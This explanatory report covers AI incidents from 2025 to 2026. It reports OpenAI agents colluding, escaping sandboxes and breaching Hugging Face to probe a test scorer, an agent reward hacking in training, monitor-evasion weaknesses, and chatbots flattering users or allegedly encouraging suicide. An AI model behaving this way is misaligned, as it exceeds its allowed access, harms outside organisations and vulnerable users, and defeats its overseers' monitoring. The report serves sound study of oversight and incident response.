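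That timing doesn't fit well with a prompt change made over the previous weekend, so there were probably at least two relevant changes. Either or both could have contributed, and the published prompt alone isn't enough to tell which. Publishing prompts helps outsiders investigate, but it didn't stop xAI from releasing the update, and the monitoring team xAI had promised in May didn't prevent 16 hours of abuse.

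Public outrage about Grok got a faster response than private complaints about Claude Code. A chatbot that praises Hitler is obviously broken, and a single screenshot can prove it. When a programming agent loses track of why it changed a file, users can't easily tell whether it has a fault or has just made an occasional mistake. Public outrage is therefore an unreliable way to detect faults that are gradual, private or confined to a few users.

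### What the accounts leave out

Outsiders can confirm parts of Anthropic's timeline from its release notes, which also revealed the delay for individual subscribers. They can't easily confirm the causes, because they don't have Anthropic's evaluation results or the faulty code. Users can extract parts of the system prompt, and InfoQ describes one user's claim that instructions to be brief remained there after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit. The instructions the user quoted differ from the 25-word and 100-word limits, so both accounts could be true.

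Motives are even harder to establish. Many customers suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has repeatedly denied degrading its models on purpose. Lower effort uses less computing power and, according to the postmortem, made users' allowances last longer. This fits an honest attempt to help customers, a need to save capacity, or both. A timeline isn't enough to tell which without records of what staff discussed before the decision.

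The postmortem also doesn't identify which team had the authority to lower the effort setting, what other options it considered, or whether anyone objected. OpenAI's postmortem on the GPT-4o update went further by disclosing that some testers had doubts before the launch. Without blaming an individual, Anthropic could describe the alternatives its product team rejected, the test results that persuaded the team, and how many complaints the company received before reversing the decision.

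## What did developers change after their own AI agents broke into outside systems?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their own agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI also began monitoring much more of its research. Most of the incidents happened during tests, training or internal work and involved no customers. They still inform decisions about deployment, because agents can harm outsiders before a model is released and the same model may later reach customers. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the worst incident.

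### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

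On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and began stopping the test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had noticed and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents had carried it out, and had already replaced two of the credentials in response. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

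OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no halt |
| 27 June | An alert that led responders to the message board and ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
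| 5 July | Agents in control of an internal service | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by agents taking ExploitGym | Began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Blocked the test completely and told Hugging Face |
| 25 July | Further results of the investigation | Stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

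The main attack took place between 11 and 13 July, after the first three warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand that agents were communicating with one another. The technical report admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### What the two investigations found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did.

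OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to steal. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's shorter account partly supports METR's conclusion, reporting that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answer. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would probably not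 have prevented the attack.

According to OpenAI's report, none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Removing the impossible tasks would have helped, but METR notes that they aren't always easy to identify.

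OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. In one earlier task, an agent copied a hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and the reward signal reinforced the cheating. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that in one run, agents had probed the surrounding computer systems more often as the run went on. It says it is now extending rewards that discourage such behaviour to more of its training, and setting limits on how much misbehaviour it will accept before intervening in a run.

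METR could not confirm that explanation. Its investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR's findings are therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did in July, but not of why the model behaved that way or whether OpenAI's changes will work. METR says in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation should cover both questions and could take weeks or months.

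The terms of access also drew criticism. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR said the removals did not affect anything important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. OpenAI had also invited the investigators back twice, the second time to provide data they had said was missing.

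Because the team had about 1,300 very long transcripts, it relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The team describes these agents as often unreliable, so its counts are approximate.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it kept running

OpenAI first contained the models involved. By 25 July it had shut down the main research model and others derived from it. It had also halted research in which advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored this work piece by piece under tighter controls.

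The next pause affected the latest models that OpenAI was preparing to deploy to customers. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses rewards, on these models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, although some of the agents in the attack ran on it. The company argued that customers received the model with safeguards that the test had left out. In preliminary experiments, Sol's standard instructions and software in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1 percent of the rate in the test. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself, after the attack.

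The attack led directly to OpenAI's decisions in July, but its later decisions were also a response to the abilities of its next model, Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's own policy then required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI gave both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, and the large run it held until 28 August was meant for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's statements don't show how long it would have held that run for either reason alone.

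OpenAI had said it would use smaller runs to gather more evidence of good behaviour before resuming the large one. Its restart announcement said new safety and security requirements were in place, but did not give a threshold for restarting or describe the results of the smaller runs. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI announced a restart, but they can't tell how close the decision was.

### A rule that favours stopping

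OpenAI's monitoring previously concentrated on staff use of its most advanced models and its largest training runs. It now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Simple detectors run continuously and pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

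The bigger change is that the system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, responders correctly worked out that ExploitGym had set off the alert but let the test continue. Under the new rule, that finding would be a reason to stop the test, provided that the monitor had given the alert its highest priority. OpenAI says its current system would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the system was improved after the attack, which makes that particular attack easier for it to detect.

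OpenAI also based a new test on the attack. It gave models ExploitGym's hardest tasks, along with apparent opportunities to compromise the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to compromise them in 56 percent of the simulations, while Astra never tried. The result is encouraging, but Astra has shown signs of recognising other tests, so it might behave differently in a real research environment.

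In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI asked California to update its AI safety law to require monitoring during training and evaluation. OpenAI's own monitoring rules remain voluntary, and the company can change them.

### The September pause and its end

OpenAI paused again in September. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

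News reports disagree about what caused the pause. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer. In one, agents took public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. In another, agents found keys to government data at the Department of Education but gathered only public information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

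OpenAI later gave a different cause for the pause, saying a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, probably by mistake. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the pause lasted 11 days, which would put its start on 20 September. The disclosure about government websites came on 25 September, so it probably didn't cause the pause, though it may have influenced when OpenAI announced the pause.

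In September, OpenAI promised to resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these and barred internet access when training its most advanced models. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though more difficult routes may remain.

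Outsiders cannot yet confirm that the repairs worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

### How quickly developers tell the people affected

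OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it found the connection. It notified other organisations later, as it reviewed its models' past activity. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These incidents varied widely in severity, so the total shouldn't be read as the number of organisations the agents broke into.

A case involving the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, moved much more slowly. The access happened in June, but the company did not discover it until August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. In October, it admitted that its response had been inadequate. A strict deadline for notifying victims would have shortened only the last part of the delay, because for most of it the company didn't know there was anything to report.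 Finding the access sooner would have required better monitoring.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Other safety-critical industries have long used them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In September, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before the training of frontier models, the most advanced ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued before the attack that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

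If OpenAI had needed a safety case before restarting its cyber tests on 7 July, it would have included the claim that agents could not communicate with each other or reach the internet. Staff had seen agents do both in late May. Anyone collecting evidence for that claim would have had good reason to ask the team that saw this, and the leaders who approved the restart might then have learned what the message board meant.

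A safety case for training is harder to write than one for a finished product, because the model doesn't exist yet. In the run that OpenAI studied, misbehaviour grew more common as training went on, so an argument that was sound at the start could have failed before the end. The developer would need to decide beforehand what evidence would stop the run, and update the case as training continued. A safety case also gives little protection if the only people who judge it are the ones who want to start training.

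### How Anthropic and Meta responded

Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own agents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three Anthropic models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5.

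Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI labs to reveal such a pause. The link to the incidents is fairly strong, although Anthropic, like OpenAI, decided for itself what counted as risky and when to resume.

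In mid-August, Anthropic had appeared to be taking the opposite course from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with a 186-page report in which Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. By then, Anthropic had probably already stopped some training. That is consistent with the report, since a company can suspend particular training environments without pausing a whole model, but outsiders comparing the companies that week lacked the information they needed.

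Meta also reported that its models had escaped from closed test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). That report is evidence of a similar fault, but it doesn't link the escapes to a decision. According to the same article, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, and Mythos 5 took most of the others. Those counts can't show which model is more dangerous unless the institute tested both equally often and on similar tasks.

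### Why did this evidence stop work?

The presence of an identifiable victim doesn't account for every decision, though it is the most obvious explanation. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July, before it had linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Earlier, it had paused internal access to its long-running model over incidents that caused no known harm to outsiders. In September it halted training after a research model got limited internet access, and reports of that incident mention no victim.

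Developers don't seem to have needed outsiders to discover the problem before they acted, either. Anthropic disclosed its own cases and then paused some work, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. But both decisions came after the Hugging Face attack had made this kind of failure notorious, so the companies may have been reacting partly to the attention brought by someone else's discovery.

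Legal exposure is a plausible reason for the pause in training, but it is harder to establish. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, and The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI developers that summer. OpenAI's technical report says that outside lawyers took part in the company's response, which is normal after a serious breach, but it doesn't say that they advised the pause. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said publicly that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which may have reduced the risk of a lawsuit.

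The clear severity of the break-ins best explains why developers made changes. When agents take control of a company's servers, engineers can establish it from logs, and the owner of the servers can confirm it. Nobody has to estimate how often it happens or decide whether users benefited. It is much harder to show that a chatbot has made someone dependent on it, and that person may give it a thumbs-up. But severity alone didn't stop work on 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI treated this as a security problem, repaired the service and resumed testing two days later.

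Stopping this work was also easier for OpenAI than withdrawing a product. The company says the new security requirements added great cost and delay to its research, but customers could keep using its existing models, so it didn't risk another protest like the one over GPT-4o.

Several of these factors arose almost at once. Between 19 and 21 July, OpenAI discovered a deeper breach of its own systems, learned that there was an outside victim and publicly admitted its role. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the authorities. The published timeline can show which decisions came before OpenAI's leaders learned of the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, but not how much each factor influenced later decisions. To determine that, an investigator would need records of what the leaders discussed between that date and the start of the two-week pause.

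## How does real-world use change public model specifications?

A model specification is a published document that states how a developer intends its models to behave. People need to know this to judge most behaviour, though some misbehaviour is obvious without it, such as an agent breaking into another company's servers. OpenAI revises its specification partly in response to real-world use, but some revisions record changes it had already made to its models or products. The clearest link between public feedback and a revision comes from a survey of about 1,000 people, though OpenAI did not adopt two of their larger requests.

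### Which instructions a model should follow

OpenAI's Model Spec gives a level of authority to each of its own rules and to each instruction a model receives. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels since September 2025, from highest to lowest, have been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. System-level instructions come from OpenAI, developer instructions from companies that build on its models, and user instructions from whoever is chatting.

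OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which accompanied the spec's first version, uses the example of a maths tutor to show that developers' instructions outrank users'. The developer has told the model to give hints but never the full solution. If a ninth-grade pupil tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints.

OpenAI tries to have few fixed rules. They mostly prohibit serious harm, so no user can get help with making a bomb. Most other rules are defaults, which people can change. For example, a user can switch off the default against abuse by asking the model to roast them.

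Some defaults are harder to change than others. A model can pick up from context that a user likes short answers, but it should give up objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reproduces an example from the October 2026 version, in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report both supporters' and critics' views, because the user hasn't requested a partisan answer.

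The 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on explaining the values that should guide the model's judgement. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as an echo of Anthropic's approach, but thezvi thinks the contrast, if anything, widened. Although the new headings resemble Anthropic's, OpenAI kept its ranking of instructions essentially unchanged.

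When giving feedback, users can point to a broken rule more easily than to a lapse of character, but explaining a value to the model may help it in situations that no rule covers.

### From the document to the model

Publishing a rule doesn't make a model follow it. In 2024, OpenAI planned to give the Model Spec to the researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The text would then affect the model through the answers they preferred. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers, but does not consider this a complete solution. It regards people, including its own staff, as the Model Spec's main readers.

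Anthropic uses its principles more directly in training. In its Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against written principles, and training then favours the answers that fit them better. Anthropic trained Claude to be less sycophantic about relationships in a similar way.

### How OpenAI revises the Model Spec

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its model specification, according to the company's March 2026 commentary on the document. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a broad group from several departments approves the final version. The text usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects its models to show within three months, so a new rule may describe behaviour that users already see or that is still in training.

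OpenAI says most revisions to its specification start when the public reports a problem or finds the text confusing, staff notice a problem during development, a company policy changes, or OpenAI launches a new capability or product. It also describes much of the writing as "translation", in which staff make existing work on behaviour and policy simpler and more consistent. Staff may therefore have settled the debate behind a rule in another document months before the rule appears in the specification.

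| Version | Main changes | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First draft, with three objectives, six rules and ten defaults | To let people discuss how models should behave |
| 12 February 2025 | Much longer text, with more on intellectual freedom and honest criticism | Outside feedback, research and experience of use |
| 12 September 2025 | Root level and rules for agents | New agent products, clarity and public input |
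| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance | To strengthen support for wellbeing |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | To codify how it builds products for teenagers |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer rules on teenagers' relationships with chatbots, false premises and the model's own limits | Clarity |
| 29 October 2026 | Five values, more on human oversight and much less on style | More capable models taking more consequential actions |

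The stated reasons are mostly too general to identify what prompted a particular edit. Five cases allow a closer comparison.

### Five edits and their likely causes

**False beliefs and flattery.** OpenAI's 2024 defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In its example, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the model has mentioned the scientific consensus. The ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model wasn't there to persuade anyone. OpenAI said it especially wanted feedback on this principle.

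The next version, from February 2025, was firmer. It says a model should politely correct false claims, give honest feedback instead of unearned praise, and keep its facts the same however a user words the question, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says the company had "heard" requests for critical feedback and made improvements in response. This is fairly strong evidence that feedback influenced the guidance on criticism, although OpenAI doesn't identify who made the requests. OpenAI doesn't give a specific reason for the firmer line on false beliefs, so any link to its invitation for comments is an inference.

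In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles to its model specification for agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf. An agent should stay within the scope its user has agreed to, and it should avoid irreversible actions where it can and disclose those it takes. OpenAI explicitly links these principles to the release of ChatGPT Agent and related research. That is strong evidence that a new product led to the edit, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was reacting to a fault in how people used it.

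OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, three and a half months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. CNA presents the attack as background to the revision, but OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives only the general reason that models are taking more consequential actions. Some passages in the revised spec closely fit the attack. thezvi quotes a root-level instruction to treat side effects as real even when a task appears to be a simulation or evaluation, and the agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. Other additions tell the model not to get around restrictions indirectly and to support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

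One edit seems to loosen the rules, which makes it harder to read the whole revision as a tightening. OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. thezvi regrets the move but passes on the view that it changes little in practice, given what users could already authorise. The evidence that the attack prompted the new text is circumstantial.

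**Mental health.** On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of its main model, to better recognise and respond to distress. It revised the Model Spec 24 days later, extending the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. It also added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

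OpenAI doesn't name an event that led to these edits. They closely match what its own research and press reports had found that year, so real-world use is a likely cause, but the evidence is circumstantial. The dates show more clearly that users got the changed model before OpenAI published the changed text, although staff may have been working from an internal draft.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenagers under 18 to its model specification. A model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent role-play with them, refuse to help them conceal harm, and encourage them to involve trusted adults when they are at risk. OpenAI said it wanted to "more clearly codify" how it was already building products for this age group.

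Lawsuits involving minors probably contributed to OpenAI's rules for teenagers. In the October 2025 version of its specification, OpenAI (2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. But its March 2026 commentary gives the rules as an example of keeping up with new capabilities and products, so the link to the lawsuits is an inference from timing and motive.

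OpenAI has published much more about public input than about the other routes. In its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A model called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's rules.

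Participants agreed with the Ranker about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. That figure of 80 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. If the study counted pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50 percent.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a model suggested new wording and tested whether it made the Ranker agree with participants more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher recognized that indirect signs of suicidal intent were important in one conversation, which the automated method missed. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so it can't be sure it understood them correctly.

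In its September 2025 release note, OpenAI attributes several improvements to this exercise, which is strong evidence that the feedback changed the specification. But OpenAI staff decided which proposals to accept, and they were less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority. Info Data's *Mille persone hanno valutato la moralità di OpenIA* (2025) reports that OpenAI decided against making answers more politically tailored because this could enable mass manipulation. OpenAI also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, saying this needed more study.

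That October, Altman announced that verified adults would get erotica after all. The survey may have encouraged him, but the participants' wishes can't be the only reason for the decision, because OpenAI had been considering the idea since at least February.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that gives the public more direct influence. It uses Polis, an online platform for group deliberation, to turn people's preferences into a constitution, then trains a model to follow it. By contrast, OpenAI's participants influenced a document that staff edited before any training took place.

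### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI began systematically testing how well its models follow the Model Spec with the February 2025 version. It used models and human experts to write difficult prompts for each principle, and reported "significant improvements" over its best system from May 2024. In March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, a small set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply better, though it attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules.

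Suppose the document had 80 rules when an old model came out and has since gained 20. The old model follows 72 of the original rules and 5 of the new ones, so it scores 77 percent. Its successor also follows 72 of the original rules but 18 of the new ones, so it scores 90 percent, even though it is no better at following the original 80. OpenAI could separate changes in the models from changes to the document by also scoring each model against the version in force when it came out.

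Using few examples makes the test broad but not very sensitive. If a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of relevant conversations, it has about a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of passing five independent scenarios. The test can reveal a rule that a model regularly ignores, but OpenAI needs real or replayed conversations to estimate how often users will encounter a violation.

A person or model also has to decide what counts as a violation. OpenAI used its Ranker to apply the rules to participants' answers, and found that the results could depend on which model did the ranking. The Ranker had also learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. So a model might agree with the public partly because its training had trained it to favor what people like.

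Outsiders can run their own tests because OpenAI put the Model Spec in the public domain and released the February 2025 prompts. They could have people, or another company's model, grade the answers. The independent study of sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues comes close to such a test. It compared models' answers with human ones, so it provides evidence of a behaviour that OpenAI discourages but doesn't measure how often any model breaks OpenAI's rules.

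### Does a published rule make feedback count?

OpenAI argues that a public specification helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and its own revisions support this. If a user had complained in May 2024 that ChatGPT gave up too easily on correcting a flat-Earther, they would have been objecting to intended behaviour and could only have argued for a different rule. After the February 2025 revision, the same complaint would have described a fault.

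In April 2025, OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though its model specification had included guidance against sycophancy for more than two months. Staff who had doubts about the update could cite that guidance, but it had no effect on the launch because none of OpenAI's launch tests checked whether the model followed it.

The rule may have helped after the launch, because OpenAI could hardly defend flattery as a deliberate choice when its own document discouraged it. The quick rollback isn't good evidence that the rule mattered, though, since public ridicule would have put OpenAI under pressure anyway. OpenAI also promised to add the tests it had lacked in April.

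The document may instead mostly record decisions made for other reasons. The edits on mental health and teenagers fit this explanation best, because OpenAI changed its model or began building the products before editing the document. More troublingly, OpenAI could remove a fault by redefining it as intended behavior. It treats a conflict between the document and what a model learned in training as a serious bug, but it may resolve the conflict by changing either the model or the document. Outsiders can at least notice such an edit, because OpenAI publishes dated versions and a list of changes.

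OpenAI may write a rule down for legal or commercial reasons, and a user may later cite the same rule in a complaint that has nothing to do with those reasons. Such a complaint can work only if the rule is specific and people can find it. The Model Spec grew from 10 pages to 63 in its first major revision. Joanne Jang, who worked on it at OpenAI, worried that few people would have time to read it properly, according to a news report reposted by Techyes.

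Examples help only if they cover difficult cases. thezvi objects that many of the examples added in October 2026 have answers that are too obvious. In one, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note to the order. Few people would disagree, so the example doesn't help much with disputes where the information is less serious or the request is less clear.

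The same revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's reasoning that good style depends on the person, language and culture, and that users' comments and context show what they prefer. This is sensible for things like answer length. With less guidance on style, a user who dislikes the model's tone will more often be expressing a preference than reporting a broken rule.

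OpenAI kept its guidance against flattery in the new version of its specification, but its models still needed correcting. On the day it published that version, it also updated GPT-6 for free users and some others to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. This was a year and a half after the GPT-4o update. The note gives no details of how OpenAI found the problem or how much the update reduced it.

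## What did lawsuits and journalism reveal about chatbot harm to vulnerable users?

Lawsuits and news reports have revealed long private conversations in which chatbots allegedly encouraged suicide, reinforced delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. Developers' routine checks are badly suited to finding such cases. Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products after families sued them, but the evidence that the suits caused the changes is mostly circumstantial. A large group of suits against OpenAI was still undecided in December 2026.

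### Why routine checks miss slow harm

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, used ChatGPT for nearly three years for things like homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026, when he decided to read the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius, he asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months the chatbot steered him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later. This is the family's account, as reported in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

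If the account is right, most of the usual checks would probably have missed the danger. Many other readers of Marcus Aurelius could have similar conversations without harm, so a system that groups chats by topic might show only a cluster about philosophy. A short A/B test would end too soon. Deployment simulation would replay only single answers, each of which might look acceptable, and the user might rate the conversation highly.

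Random sampling can also miss a warning that is obvious in the full chat history, or show only part of it. Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking an anti-seizure drug. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal. The New York Times reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about it at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. If each concern came in a separate message and OpenAI checked a random 1 in every 1,000 messages, it would have had about a 15 percent chance of picking any of the 158, and the reviewer would probably have seen that message without the rest.

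After Wan died, OpenAI's records would have shown only that she had stopped writing, which people often do for ordinary reasons. When her parents in China couldn't reach her, they asked acquaintances to check on her.

### What a lawsuit can uncover

A family with access to the account can read every conversation in order and compare them with what was happening in the user's life. The company may hold the same messages, but it has little reason to read them together until somebody complains. Families' lawyers naturally quote the worst passages, so judging a case fairly requires the full transcript.

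A suit can also force a company to hand over records. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In the petition that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), seven plaintiffs suing OpenAI said they expected terabytes of data and testimony from company witnesses. Such records could show whether staff noticed a danger, who considered it and what they decided. A chat transcript can't show any of this, and companies' postmortems usually omit most of it.

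Legal discovery is slow, and the public may never see the results, because the parties often agree to keep documents confidential and may settle before anyone testifies. Reporters can be much faster. The New York Times investigation of the GPT-4o update revealed the staff Slack channel about sycophancy and the "Code Orange" memo within months, because employees talked. But readers can't question an unnamed employee or find out what that person left out, the way opposing lawyers can with a witness.

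Lawsuits also give developers a stronger financial reason to look for harm, because they may have to pay damages. Without that risk, the reason is weak if long conversations bring in revenue and the harm falls on users. A developer may respond by fixing the product, but it may also settle quietly or fight the claim.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, mostly created by other users. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after forming a deep relationship with the company's chatbots. Garcia claimed that the relationship made him withdraw from his family and that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

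Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google. Google had made a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI in 2024 and hired both founders, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

In May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims go ahead, but accounts differ on whether the ruling defined the chatbot as a product. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) says in its title that it did. The distinction matters because the company could invoke the constitutional protection of free speech if a chatbot's answers counted as speech. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's point of view, says that claims of defective design and failure to warn proceeded, but that whether the chatbot was a product remained open. On either reading,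 the judge had not decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. The filing in Florida described a "mediated settlement in principle", which still needed final terms and court approval. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the families got any promise about safety as well as money. The settlement may have been the best result for the families, but it ended the chance of a public trial.

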